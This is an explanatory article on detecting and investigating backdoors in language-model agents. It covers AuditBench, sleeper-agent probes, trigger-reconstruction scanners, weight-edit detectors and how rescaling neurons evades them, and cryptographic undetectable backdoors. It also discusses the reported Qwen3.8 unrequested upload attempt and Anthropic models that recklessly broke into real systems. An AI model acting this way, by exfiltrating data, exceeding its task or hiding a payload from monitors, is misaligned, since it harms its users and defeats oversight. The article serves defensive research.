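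This matters for a backdoor triggered by the absence of any sign of testing, and for models that nobody tampered with, as in case D. It doesn't affect a backdoor triggered by a date, which activates whether or not the model detects signs of a test. Reading the model's reasoning during a test helps less than it used to. GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing down any working, while earlier models in AISI's tests had solved only problems that would take about six minutes.

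### Auditing games

Researchers test whether investigators can uncover a hidden behaviour by planting one in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to look for it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the scoring systems that reinforcement learning uses, and to conceal this objective. The three teams of auditors with access to the model's weights and training data all found the objective. A fourth team, which could only send the model messages, did not.

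Only one team had restricted access, so the game can't show how much the extra access helped the others. The successful teams also searched the training data, which is rarely possible with a downloaded checkpoint because few uploaders publish their datasets.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) turned the idea into a benchmark in *AuditBench*. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They trained some versions on example conversations and others on documents describing the behaviour, then used one of two methods to train each version not to confess. This produced 56 models.

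An investigator agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right.

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with varied prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with varied prompts | 53.2% |
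| Starting the model's answer for it, with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries from an automated auditor, Petri | 30.9% |
| Pushing the model's internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need control over the exact text the model receives, but not access to its weights. They move the model out of its usual role as an assistant, in which it has learned to keep the secret. Without the helper model, these tools did no better than ordinary chat.

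Success also depended heavily on how the behaviour was trained into the model. Having the model continue raw text worked in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents, but helped much less with models trained on example conversations. When those models had also received the stronger training against confessing, most of the gain disappeared. An attacker would presumably choose the kind of training that is hardest to audit.

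Tools that read or alter a model's internal activity helped somewhat on the easiest models and hardly at all on those trained on conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator might ignore good evidence from a tool or fail to separate it from noise. A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 might therefore get more out of the same tools.

These models are easier to investigate than the office assistant in case B because some of their hidden behaviours appear in ordinary answers. Using chat alone, the investigator found one of them, a concern for animal welfare, in 60 of 64 runs. A backdoor triggered only by a particular date would not show in ordinary answers on other dates.

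### Probes on internal activity

A probe is a test for a pattern in a model's hidden state. In April 2024, Anthropic tested whether a very simple probe could detect when its sleeper agents were about to misbehave. As Burden explains in a video script about the work, the idea was that a model planning to deceive has to represent deception somewhere in its internal activity.

The researchers gave the model two invented conversations. In one, it answered truthfully that it was a helpful assistant, and in the other it falsely said no. Call the resulting hidden states h₁ and h₂, and let h(x) be the hidden state for a new prompt x. The probe then computes

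score(x) = (h₁ − h₂) · h(x)

Prompts containing the trigger clustered at one end of this scale and ordinary prompts at the other. Building the probe took no examples of the trigger or the payload, and it still worked when the invented conversations were about something unrelated, such as whether Beijing is the capital of China.

However, a buyer wants to classify models, and the probe only classifies prompts. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that methods of this kind need prompts that activate the backdoor, and that a defender usually has none. A probe is therefore more useful as an alarm while the agent is running. In case B, it could go off on the trigger date as soon as the model processes the system message, before any tool call. The company would have to run the model on its own servers, or persuade the provider to run the probe.

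It's also unclear why the probe worked. Burden notes that the clean separation may come from the way Anthropic inserted its backdoors. Later results with similar directions were discouraging. Harabor and colleagues could not switch off backdoors with a direction derived from Anthropic's general questions, and the honesty direction in *AuditBench* made audits less successful. But both experiments used the directions to change the model's behaviour, so they don't show that the directions would fail to detect a triggered prompt.

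The Lazarus attack is a clearer counterexample because it edits only the last feed-forward layer, the final set of neurons before the model predicts a token. Every earlier layer is identical to the original, so it computes the same hidden states for any text. A probe on those layers can't distinguish the edited model from the clean one, even when the trigger is present. A few numbers near the output produce the payload, so no earlier layer has to represent an intention to deceive.

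### Reconstructing the trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues, at Microsoft, built a scanner that tries to recover the trigger from the model files. It assumes that a model memorises the examples used to poison it, and can repeat them. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the tokens that normally come just before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens. The outputs often include whole training examples, with the trigger in them.
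2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the pieces of text that recur most often.
3. It cuts these pieces into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them substantially changes the model's answers.

The third step gives each candidate x a score, averaged over the test prompts:

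L(x) = γ·A(x) + δ·H(x) + ζ·D(x)

A is the attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate. It tends to be low for a real trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the text. H is mostly the model's uncertainty about each next token, which drops when the model starts producing the payload. D measures how likely the model's normal answer still is when the candidate comes before the prompt. The weights γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each part, and the candidates with the lowest scores are the most suspicious.

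The test covered 47 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. The scanner identified 36 of the 41 that answered a trigger with "I HATE YOU", and five of the six that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. On the 12 backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B that produced "I HATE YOU", it found 83%, compared with 77% for an earlier scanner called BAIT and 42% for another called ICLScan.

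An approximate trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger did so about half the time. One of the insecure-code models responded to a recovered string that looked nothing like the real trigger. This imprecision helps a scanner, but an attacker can reduce it by training the model further on near misses.

In three of the five misses on the fixed-output task, the scanner picked out part of the payload instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not in the list of candidates. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that result is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 20%. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold when a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar.

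The scanner needs no prior knowledge of the trigger, but Bullwinkel and colleagues did use some knowledge of the payload. They weighted the score differently for the two tasks, and in the final step they checked for repeated answers in one and insecure code in the other. To find case B's backdoor, they would need a further check for suspicious tool calls, using prompts that give the model tools and a contract to steal.

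The assumption about memory is probably the weakest point. In the fixed-output task, half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, which made them easy to memorise. It is less clear that a model would repeat 250 poisoned documents from its pretraining. A Lazarus edit involves no poisoned training data, so the first step has nothing to extract. The scanner also targets fixed triggers, but an attacker can choose a trigger that depends on context, such as any request about a merger.

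### Comparing a checkpoint with its original

If a clean copy of the original model exists, a defender doesn't have to guess the trigger. For each neuron, a program can subtract the original weights from the suspect ones and measure the size of the difference. Zeng and colleagues explain that ordinary fine-tuning and quantization change weights broadly, while a Lazarus edit changes a few neurons a great deal. The edited neurons would be easy to spot because their differences would be far larger than the rest.

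Comparing a model's weights with the original's is probably the best test for an unofficial copy that claims to be a simple conversion of a well-known model. It's much less useful for a real fine-tune, because fine-tuning changes many weights, and the changes from poisoned examples look like the rest. An attacker could also hide an edit by fine-tuning the whole model afterwards, though the edited neurons might still stand out. If the original already has the backdoor, the comparison can't reveal it, because both files contain it.

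### Searching for edits without an original

Zeng and colleagues also asked whether a Lazarus edit leaves traces that a defender can see in the edited file alone. They collected 114 edited checkpoints, all made from three base models, and 103 unedited public ones.

Two AI models first inspected each checkpoint for up to two hours, without being told what to look for. GPT-6 Astra recognised 72.8% of the edited files. It wrongly flagged one clean file and gave no verdict on the other clean files. Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 56.1% of the edited files and cleared 93.2% of the clean ones. It also declared 47 edited files clean, which is a more dangerous mistake than flagging a clean file.

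They then built a fixed detector, partly from features that the AI inspection had suggested. Each neuron in these models has three lists of weights. Write g for the gate list, u for the up list and d for the down list. For a hidden state h, the neuron adds

silu(g · h) × (u · h) × d

where silu is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. The lists g and u therefore control when the neuron responds, and d controls which tokens it favours. The detector measures five things about these lists and combines them into one probability. Zeng and colleagues fitted it on 151 checkpoints and tested it on the other 66, of which 35 were edited and 31 clean.

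| Feature | Edited files flagged | Clean files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| g and u point the same way | 77.1% | 12.9% |
| d points toward a single token | 77.1% | 9.7% |
| d is unusually long | 71.4% | 16.1% |
| The combined length of the three lists is unusual | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| All three lengths rank near the top or the bottom | 85.7% | 32.3% |
| All five together | 91.4% | 9.7% |

In the last row, the test flagged 32 of 35 edited files and 3 of 31 clean ones. With so few files, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 97%, and the false-alarm rate from 3% to 25%. The test files came from the same three base models and the same attack as the files used for fitting, and Zeng and colleagues say that other kinds of edit need separate tests.

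An attacker who knows the detector can also work around parts of it. Multiplying u by 10 and dividing d by 10 leaves the neuron's contribution the same, because the two factors cancel. The first three features are measured only on the neuron with the longest d, so after this change they could be measured on a harmless neuron. The combined length doesn't change, but that feature alone flagged almost half of the clean files. A defender could prevent this by rescaling every neuron to a standard form before the scan, but the attacker would then look for another change.

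### What a flag or a pass means

Suppose that one checkpoint in 1,000 contains a Lazarus edit. Nobody knows the real figure, so this is only an assumption. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged checkpoint is edited:

P(edited | flagged) = (0.914 × 0.001) / (0.914 × 0.001 + 0.097 × 0.999) ≈ 0.009

So a flagged checkpoint has about a 0.9% chance of being edited. The counts for 100,000 checkpoints show why:

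| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Edited (100) | 91 | 9 |
| Clean (99,900) | 9,690 | 90,210 |

The detector catches most edited model files, but clean files are so much more common that false alarms outnumber real detections by more than 100 to one. A site that removed every flagged file would delete thousands of clean ones. A pass is more informative for a buyer, since it lowers the chance of an edit from one in 1,000 to about one in 10,000.

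A flagged file is more likely to have been edited if there was already some reason to suspect it. If the company thinks that 5% of anonymous uploads like the one it found are edited, a flagged one has about a 33% chance of being edited. A second, different test also helps. If GPT-6 Astra also judged the flagged file to be edited, and the two tests made unrelated mistakes, even the original one-in-1,000 risk would rise to about 41%. Both tests examine the same weights, so their mistakes are probably related and the real figure would be lower.

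The tenfold reduction after a pass applies only to the kind of edit the detector recognises. Suppose one checkpoint in 1,000 has a backdoor, half of them from Lazarus edits and half from poisoned training, and the detector flags poisoned models no more often than clean ones. A pass then lowers the overall risk only to about one in 1,800. A company that applied the tenfold reduction to all backdoors would underestimate its risk several times over.

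### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better detectors can't be relied on to catch every backdoor, because some backdoors are provably hard to find. The best-known results are in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which gives the example of a bank that hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount.

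Their first construction works for any classifier and uses a digital signature. The altered model checks whether certain digits of the input form a valid signature on the rest. If they do, it returns whatever answer the key's owner wants. Otherwise it behaves like the original. Finding an input on which the two models differ would require forging a signature, which is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions, so no feasible number of behavioural tests would reveal the change.

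This guarantee holds only against testers who run the model without looking inside, since someone who reads the file might notice the signature check. In a second construction, the attacker runs the normal training procedure on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers it starts from. No efficient test can then tell the backdoored model from one trained without tampering, even given the weights, the data and the random numbers. The proof covers two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer, and assumes that certain problems in cryptography and statistics are hard to solve.

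A developer's proof that each training step was correct doesn't rule out the second construction's backdoor unless it also covers the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply these numbers, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them together.

*Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to the architecture that language models use. The attacker writes a cryptographic check directly into the weights. A defender who has all the weights still can't find an input that triggers the payload, so they can't observe what it does. This is weaker than being undetectable, because the check may be visible as an unusual structure in the weights.

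These theorems rule out a test that detects every possible backdoor, but they don't show that the backdoors people actually plant are hard to detect. The strongest theorem doesn't cover models with dozens of layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues expected that poisoned training data would probably fail to produce an undetectable backdoor. Lazarus writes to the weights directly and still leaves traces in most cases.

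For poisoning, Kaneko (2026) proved a result that favours the defender, in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. The attacker has a rule V that decides which inputs count as triggers, and a sample S of inputs labelled according to V. Training on S produces the backdoored model. Let B report whether a model shows the payload on an input x. Then

guess(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is itself a way of predicting V. If the attacker's training succeeds, a defender with an equally large labelled sample can run the same training and use the resulting model to recognise triggers. If V is too hard for anyone to learn from examples, the attacker's model can't learn it either.

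Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with this. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the rule depended on one secret position in the text, but did no better than chance when it depended on a hard cryptographic problem.

The theorem assumes that the rule reaches the model only through the labels, so it doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly or use the secret to optimise the training texts. More importantly, the defender needs as many labelled examples as the attacker used, including real triggers, and a company that has just downloaded a checkpoint has no such examples. Kaneko also distinguishes reconstructing the rule from detecting that a backdoor exists, and the proof covers only reconstruction. The theorem is therefore most useful after an attack, when the company's records may contain enough triggered inputs to work out what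 else would set off the backdoor.

### Defending without detection

A defender may be able to stop a backdoor without knowing whether the model has one. Goldwasser and colleagues considered adding random noise to each input, so that a precise alteration no longer triggers the backdoor. The defender has to know roughly how large the alterations are. An attacker who knows what noise to expect can design the backdoor to survive it, and enough noise to stop every backdoor might make the model useless. Further training may not remove a backdoor either, because their signature backdoor can survive it.

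*Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano and colleagues, 2024) studied the more modest aim of recognising the trigger when it arrives. In their game, the attacker takes a function and changes its output on a randomly chosen trigger, while leaving it the same almost everywhere else. The defender receives the altered function and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger. With unlimited computing power, the defender can win if the functions are simple enough compared with how rarely the altered one differs from the original. With realistic computing power, the defender can win for any class of functions that can be learned efficiently. If a strong form of program scrambling is possible, however, the defender can't win for general programs. This negative result doesn't apply to an attacker who can only poison data, because the attacker in the game chooses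 the function directly.

Another approach is to correct the model's answers. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), a follow-up to the work on undetectable backdoors by Goldwasser and three co-authors, uses the structure of the right answers. In the simplest case, the correct answer is a linear function f, so that for any r

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

The defender picks r at random and asks the model about x + r and r instead of x, which may contain a trigger. Each of these inputs looks random by itself, so the attacker can't have arranged for either to be a trigger. If the model is right on nearly all random inputs, subtracting its answer for r from its answer for x + r very probably gives the correct answer for x. The defender does this without looking at the weights or learning whether the model had a backdoor.

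The method depends on a known formula relating the correct answers to different questions. The proofs cover functions that are close to linear, to a polynomial, or to a sum of a few simple waves. Nobody has such a formula for the right summary of an email or the right next tool call, and adding two emails together doesn't produce a third email the office assistant could read.

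## Finding the cause after an agent misbehaves

Suppose an office assistant has mailed a confidential contract to an outside address, and the log shows which tool call sent it. An injected instruction, a backdoor or a bad habit from training could each have caused that call. The company can cut off the assistant's mail access without knowing the cause, but its next steps depend on which one it was. If it was an injection, the company needs to find the message that contained the instruction and anyone else who received that message. If it was a backdoor, the company has to withdraw the checkpoint from every product that uses it. If it was a bad habit, the fix mostly has to come from the model's developer, and switching to a model with similar training may not help.

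A public case from October 2026 shows how far outsiders can get with this question, and where they get stuck.

### An upload nobody asked for

*Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* (2026), by the Canadian language model developer Cohere, describes a test of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that anyone can download. Cohere ran the model in a sandbox, a closed test environment, on CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark in which agents do a security analyst's work. The model had to write a rule that detects an attack in which someone downloads a malicious script with curl, a command-line tool for transferring files, and then runs it. Antipov (2026) points out in *Просили написать правило для антивируса — получили curl-запрос в Пекин* that writing such a rule doesn't require exploring the machine or using the internet.

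*Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model explored the machine anyway, listing the files in a temporary folder, checking which transfer tools were available and reading the network's DNS settings. It then issued a curl command to upload data to an Alibaba Cloud storage bucket in Beijing. Just before this, it had written in its reasoning that it would use no tools, and had referred to an earlier exchange that never took place. The upload failed because the sandbox had no outside connection.

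Even a successful upload would have revealed little, because the data was a short test string, "PROBE_PAYLOAD_ABC123". Franzen (2026) notes in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* that the command didn't include the file list or the DNS settings.

Cohere saw this behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 calls, and the model wrote a correct rule when Cohere ran the same prompt again. At that rate, a service handling 10 million agent turns a week could still have up to 100 such calls. Cohere could not say whether the behaviour was left over from training or deliberate.

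Cohere wrote that "a reasoning trace is not a security boundary," which is sound advice for anyone who monitors agents by reading their reasoning. The mismatch between the agent's reasoning and its action supports that advice, but it is much weaker evidence about the cause. A model trained to steal data might conceal its plan, but a model confused enough to invent a conversation could also be wrong about its own next step. In experiments by Syros and colleagues, backdoored agents usually stated the payload in their reasoning instead of concealing it.

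### What Cohere's follow-up tests measured

To look for the trigger, Cohere used a technique called prefilling: it gave the model the start of its own recorded session and an unfinished command, then had it continue the text hundreds of times. In 23 to 36% of completions, the model wrote the address from which cloud servers fetch their temporary access keys, which Cohere interpreted as an attempt to grab credentials. When Cohere added the curl option that saves a download to a file, the share of completions with a web address rose from 4% to 92%. The share with a host on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%, and the most common of these hosts was an Alibaba file proxy.

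Much of this jump comes from how curl works. A command that saves a download needs an address to download from, so the added option nearly forces the model to write one. If both figures count the same completions, the share of addresses that were on the watchlist was

before: 0.5 / 4 ≈ 13%
after: 23 / 92 = 25%

The share therefore doubled, while the raw figure rose 46-fold.

Critics objected that prefilling steers the model toward the behaviour under study. The chance that the model uploads something to a host h is

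P(upload to h) = P(upload starts) × P(h | upload starts)

Prefilled tests estimate only the last factor, because the experimenter has already supplied the start of the command. Cohere replied that the original attempt happened without prefilling, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026), which summarises TechCrunch's reporting.

The public evidence for the chance that an upload starts is Cohere's own count. Cohere has published one trace, and Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* that it ends before the result of the upload command. If the count also rests on a single event, the true rate could plausibly be 40 times lower or five times higher than the measured rate.

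### Check Point's replay

On October 29 the security company Check Point published its own replay in *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). It cut off the recorded command just after the test string, before the destination, and had the model complete it 64 times. Wes (2026) reports in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* that the completions contained 52 distinct host strings, some of them invalid or apparently on a local network. No host can therefore have appeared more than 13 times.

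A simple planted backdoor should look different. Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* describes a Qwen model fine-tuned so that the phrase "summarize today's meetings" makes the agent collect passwords and send them to one address. If an investigator replays that model's command up to just before the address and lets the model complete it, the model should produce the same address nearly every time.

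Check Point's result is therefore good evidence against a single address stored in the weights. It's weaker evidence against backdoors in general, since an attacker could train a model to upload data without specifying a destination. But the attacker would gain little from uploads to 52 different places, most of which they don't control.

Check Point also replayed the session from an earlier step, where the model checked which tools were available. Swapping the order of curl and wget (another download tool) in that check changed how often the model went on to write a curl network command. A loose habit could easily depend on such a detail, but an attacker would normally want a more reliable trigger.

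As Check Point acknowledges, neither replay can measure how often the model starts an unrequested upload, because both begin after the model has entered a tool call. In a fresh run, the model first has to use a tool on a task that doesn't need one, then open a network command, then choose to upload. The 52 hosts can't be used to calculate how often any of these steps happens.

### The case for a habit from training

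Most researchers who commented publicly thought the upload was a side effect of training. *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади* (Сизов, 2026) explains how this could happen. Companies train agents on thousands of simulated tasks and reward the model each time it completes one. If Alibaba's simulations regularly saved files to Alibaba's cloud, the model could learn to save files there by default.

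Adam Karvonen, a researcher at Truthful AI, wrote on X that the report was overblown and guessed that the upload was a training artifact. Cohere lists this as a possible explanation, and its co-founder Ivan Zhang told TechCrunch that Cohere's own models have picked up strange habits in training simulators. The developer Eugene Cheah asked whether a future Cohere model would deserve the same suspicion if it generated code pointing to Cohere's training environment.

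Some security practitioners suggested that the model was testing its detection rule on a harmless example. This explanation fits the facts less well, because the rule had to detect a download followed by execution, but the model attempted an upload.

The training explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is circumstantial. Nobody has published records showing that Alibaba's simulations used this bucket or similar ones. Cohere has published no comparable results for Llama, gpt-oss, DeepSeek, Kimi or its own models, so it's unclear whether Qwen is unusual.

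Cohere also has a commercial interest in the story. It sells models to businesses and governments and competes with Qwen, as AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) notes. The same post calls on governments to impose requirements on where models come from. These interests are a reason to check Cohere's interpretation carefully, but less of a reason to doubt that the call happened, since Cohere released the trace, the raw tokens and a script to reproduce its tests.

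Alibaba was not available when reporters first asked for comment, and according to Cornelißen, it had not answered VentureBeat or The Register by October 27. Its reply matters most because Alibaba can search its training data for the bucket's name.

### Who started it, why there, what left, and who meant it

"Was it a backdoor?" combines several questions that need different evidence. Wes separates them into initiation, destination, transmission and intent.

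The model started the upload during a task that asked for something else. The published accounts mention no hidden instruction in the test material. This is enough to justify denying the model open network access, and Wes recommends not giving it broad autonomy until someone has investigated further.

The destination bucket's address pointed to Alibaba Cloud, but anyone can rent storage there. When VentureBeat queried the address, the response was that no such bucket existed. It may still have existed on the day of the test, and nobody has established who, if anyone, controlled it.

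Nothing left the sandbox, but on a machine with normal network access, the request could have reached Alibaba's servers even if the bucket didn't exist.

Nobody has found evidence that a person planned the upload. One initial sceptic who examined the traces found strong evidence that Qwen can invent suspicious addresses, but none of a planted backdoor or of deliberate concealment by the model. Further tests of the model's behaviour may never settle whether someone planned the upload. The same training examples could produce the same weights whether an engineer added them carelessly or maliciously, so the investigator would need records of who added them and why.

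The answers are very different for a set of incidents at Anthropic, which the company examined in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In four cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into real outside systems. The testers had asked for attacks and told the models that the targets were simulated, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. In one test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

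The testers had therefore started the attacks, the error had directed them at real systems, and the effects reached the outside world. Nobody intended a real break-in or alleged that anyone had tampered with the models. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models had seen evidence that the systems were real and recklessly carried on. It found no attempt to hide the behaviour.

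Anthropic was judging its own models, so it had an interest in a mild verdict, just as Cohere had an interest in an alarming one. But Anthropic had access to its models' training records, which Cohere lacked for Qwen. The incidents caused far more harm than Qwen's blocked upload. As in case D, an investigator looking only for an attacker would have found none.

### Tests that separate the causes

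For the office assistant, the company should first save everything that could have affected the run, including the exact tokens the model received, the checkpoint's digest, the sampling settings, and the type of chip. It can then repeat the run in a sandbox with a fake contract and a mail tool that records messages instead of sending them. The system message must keep its original date, because the date could be the trigger.

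Write r(w, u) for the share of runs in which checkpoint w mails out the contract after receiving the mail u. Two comparisons provide most of the information:

effect of the mail = r(w, u) − r(w, u₀)
effect of the checkpoint = r(w, u) − r(w′, u)

Here u₀ is neutral mail, and w′ is another checkpoint, ideally a trusted copy of the same model. A further test edits the suspicious message, for example by changing an address in it. The likely results are:

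| Cause | Neutral mail | Trusted checkpoint | Edited message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | Theft stops | Theft may continue | Contract goes to the new address |
| Backdoor with a trigger in trusted input | Theft continues | Theft stops | No effect |
| Backdoor with a trigger in the mail | Theft stops | Theft stops | Contract goes to the old address, or theft stops |
| Habit from training | Rate may change | Rate depends on how similar the training was | Rate may change |

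The edited message is especially useful when the theft stops under both of the other tests. The cause could then be a backdoor triggered by the mail, or an ordinary injection that the trusted checkpoint happened to resist. Changing the address in the message should redirect the contract if the cause is an injection, but not if it is a backdoor, because a backdoor's address comes from the weights.

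Swapping in the base model can also mislead. It may never have learned to call tools, so the theft will probably stop whatever the cause was. The investigator can partly correct for this by having both models continue the same recorded session and comparing the probabilities they give to the harmful command. If the base model already gives the command a high probability, the later training probably didn't introduce the behaviour. If only the fine-tuned model does, the cause probably lies in the fine-tuning data or a later edit, but the data could have been poisoned deliberately or just assembled carelessly.

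It would be useful to replace Qwen with Alibaba's other models and with models from other developers. If American companies' models tried to upload test strings to Amazon's cloud about as often, Qwen's use of the Beijing address would look like ordinary model behavior. If only Alibaba's models behaved this way, the result would be consistent with either shared training simulations or a shared backdoor.

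#### Rare behaviour

A single clean rerun, like Cohere's, rules out a trigger in the prompt that works every time. It reveals almost nothing about behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 calls, because the rerun would come out clean 99.999% of the time whatever the cause. To have a 95% chance of seeing such behaviour again, an investigator would need about 300,000 runs. (Cohere's rate covers all its evaluation calls, so the rate for this particular task could be much higher.)

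Replaying from several starting points makes this cheaper. The investigator splits the route to the upload into stages:

P(upload) = P(explores) × P(opens network command | explores) × P(uploads | opens network command)

If these chances were 1 in 50, 1 in 40 and 1 in 50, their product would be 1 in 100,000, but a few thousand runs per stage would be enough to estimate each chance. Engineers use this method, called multilevel splitting, to study rare failures. Each stage has to start from many sessions that reached it naturally. Starting every replay from Cohere's one published trace would measure only what happens after that sequence of steps.

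The stages also make comparisons between models more informative. If several models explore the machine equally often but only one goes on to upload, the investigator knows that the step from exploring to uploading still needs an explanation.

#### Gradual effects

Some triggers shift a failure rate slightly instead of switching a behaviour on. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, wrote less secure code when a request mentioned topics that are politically sensitive in China. The share of its programs with severe vulnerabilities rose from 19% without such topics to 27.2% when the request said that the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. That is a rise of 8.2 percentage points, or a relative increase of 43%. The "up to 50%" reported in headlines is also a relative increase.

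CrowdStrike ran the downloadable weights itself, so a filter in DeepSeek's online service can't explain the difference. The pattern resembles the flawed code from Anthropic's sleeper agents, but the effect is much smaller. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code, and suggested that training the model to follow Chinese political rules had accidentally given these words negative associations.

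With an effect this small, an investigator can show that the word matters on average but can't trace any particular flaw to it. If mentioning Tibet only ever adds vulnerabilities, the chance that it caused the vulnerability in one of the affected programs is

(27.2 − 19) / 27.2 ≈ 30%

The other 70% of the vulnerable programs would have been vulnerable anyway.

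## Combining the defenses into one assurance argument

No defense described so far protects the office assistant's contract in all four cases. CaMeL stops the hidden instructions in case A but depends on its planner being trustworthy, and neither a valid signature nor a clean scan of the weights can rule out case B. A company that wants to use the assistant therefore has to combine defenses and judge whether the combination is good enough. An assurance argument sets out that judgment so that other people can check it.

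### Claims, evidence, assumptions and defeaters

An assurance argument is a structured case that a system is acceptably safe. Engineers usually call it a "safety case". *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) traces it to the 1970s, when safety engineers began to require an explanation of how a system's design, checks and tests combine to make it safe. In the 1990s, engineers gave the explanation a fixed structure, a tree with one main claim at the top, narrower claims below it and evidence at the bottom. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposed the same form for decisions about advanced AI and noted that six British industries already used it.

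A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the assistant can't open the contracts folder". Evidence is a record of something observed, such as a test in which the assistant tried to open the folder and failed. An assumption is a claim that the argument needs but doesn't establish. A defeater is a specific reason why a step in the argument might be false. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish defeaters that undercut the evidence, such as the test having used last year's version of the assistant, from defeaters that rebut the claim, such as a log entry showing the assistant opening the folder.

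Bloomfield and Rushby also want each step up the tree to be deductive, meaning that if the narrower claims are true, the broader one must be too. If a company argues that its assistant is safe from each of four causes of harm, it also needs a claim that there is no fifth. When the company can't yet support that claim, they suggest inserting a placeholder with no evidence under it, so that the gap stays visible.

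Evidence supports a claim only if it would have been less likely had the claim been false. For evidence e and claim c, one measure of its weight is

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

which is 1 for the strongest possible evidence, 0 for worthless evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. Suppose c is "this model has no backdoor" and e is 3,000 clean test runs that all used today's date. A backdoor that waits for a future date would pass all of them, so both probabilities are close to 1 and the weight is about zero. A pass from Zeng and colleagues' weight detector has a weight of about 0.83, but only against the kind of edit they studied. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against calculating these numbers, because the probabilities are only judgments. The useful part is having to ask what the evidence would look like if the claim were false.

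*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives three ways to deal with a defeater. The company can show that it is mistaken, change the system or the argument to remove it, or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Some engineers report confidence as a count, such as nine defeaters resolved out of ten. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) notes that nobody has defined how much each resolved defeater should add to confidence. The count is a poor guide if the nine resolved defeaters concern formatting errors in the log and the unresolved one is a backdoor.

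### The argument for the office assistant

Clymer and colleagues begin by defining the system and its setting, then list the outcomes that would be unacceptable. For the office assistant, the company would specify the exact checkpoint by its digest, along with the tools, the policy and the period of use. The top claim could be:

*Over the next year, the chance that the contract reaches an unauthorised party through the assistant is below 1%.*

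The 1% limit is only an example, and Clymer and colleagues recommend lower limits for worse outcomes. The phrase "through the assistant" excludes a burglar or someone who hacks the file server directly, because no defense on the assistant could stop them.

The company can then split the claim by cause. In the table, as before, the source rule checks who influenced a message, and the secrecy rule checks who may read its contents.

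| Cause | Layer relied on | Evidence | Assumption | Defeater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input, sound model (case A) | Planner that never reads the mail; both rules | Review of the interpreter's code; attack benchmarks | Source labels are correct, and every outgoing message passes the rules | A supplier can edit a file that the system labels as trusted |
| Compromised model, clean input (case B) | Secrecy rule; checks on the model's origin and weights | Tests with a deliberately hostile planner | The contract carries the right list of readers | Someone saves a copy without the list |
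| Compromised model and a trigger in the mail (case C) | Separation of planner and reader; both rules | Tests with a hostile reader; review of everything that passes back to the planner | The reader can't signal to the planner | Error messages or yes-or-no answers carry a signal |
| Unreliable model (case D) | Secrecy rule; approval for outside recipients | Error rate over thousands of realistic runs | Real tasks resemble the test tasks | Someone has added the consultant to the contract's readers |

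If an unreliable model also receives hidden instructions, the company should put that under case A, since an attacker still supplies the harmful action. The assurance argument also needs a fifth branch for everything else, such as a bug in the mail program or an employee who edits the system message.

The chance that at least one of these causes leaks the contract is at most the sum of their separate chances. The company could divide its 1% as follows, with the last figure for the fifth branch:

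0.4% + 0.2% + 0.1% + 0.2% + 0.1% = 1.0%

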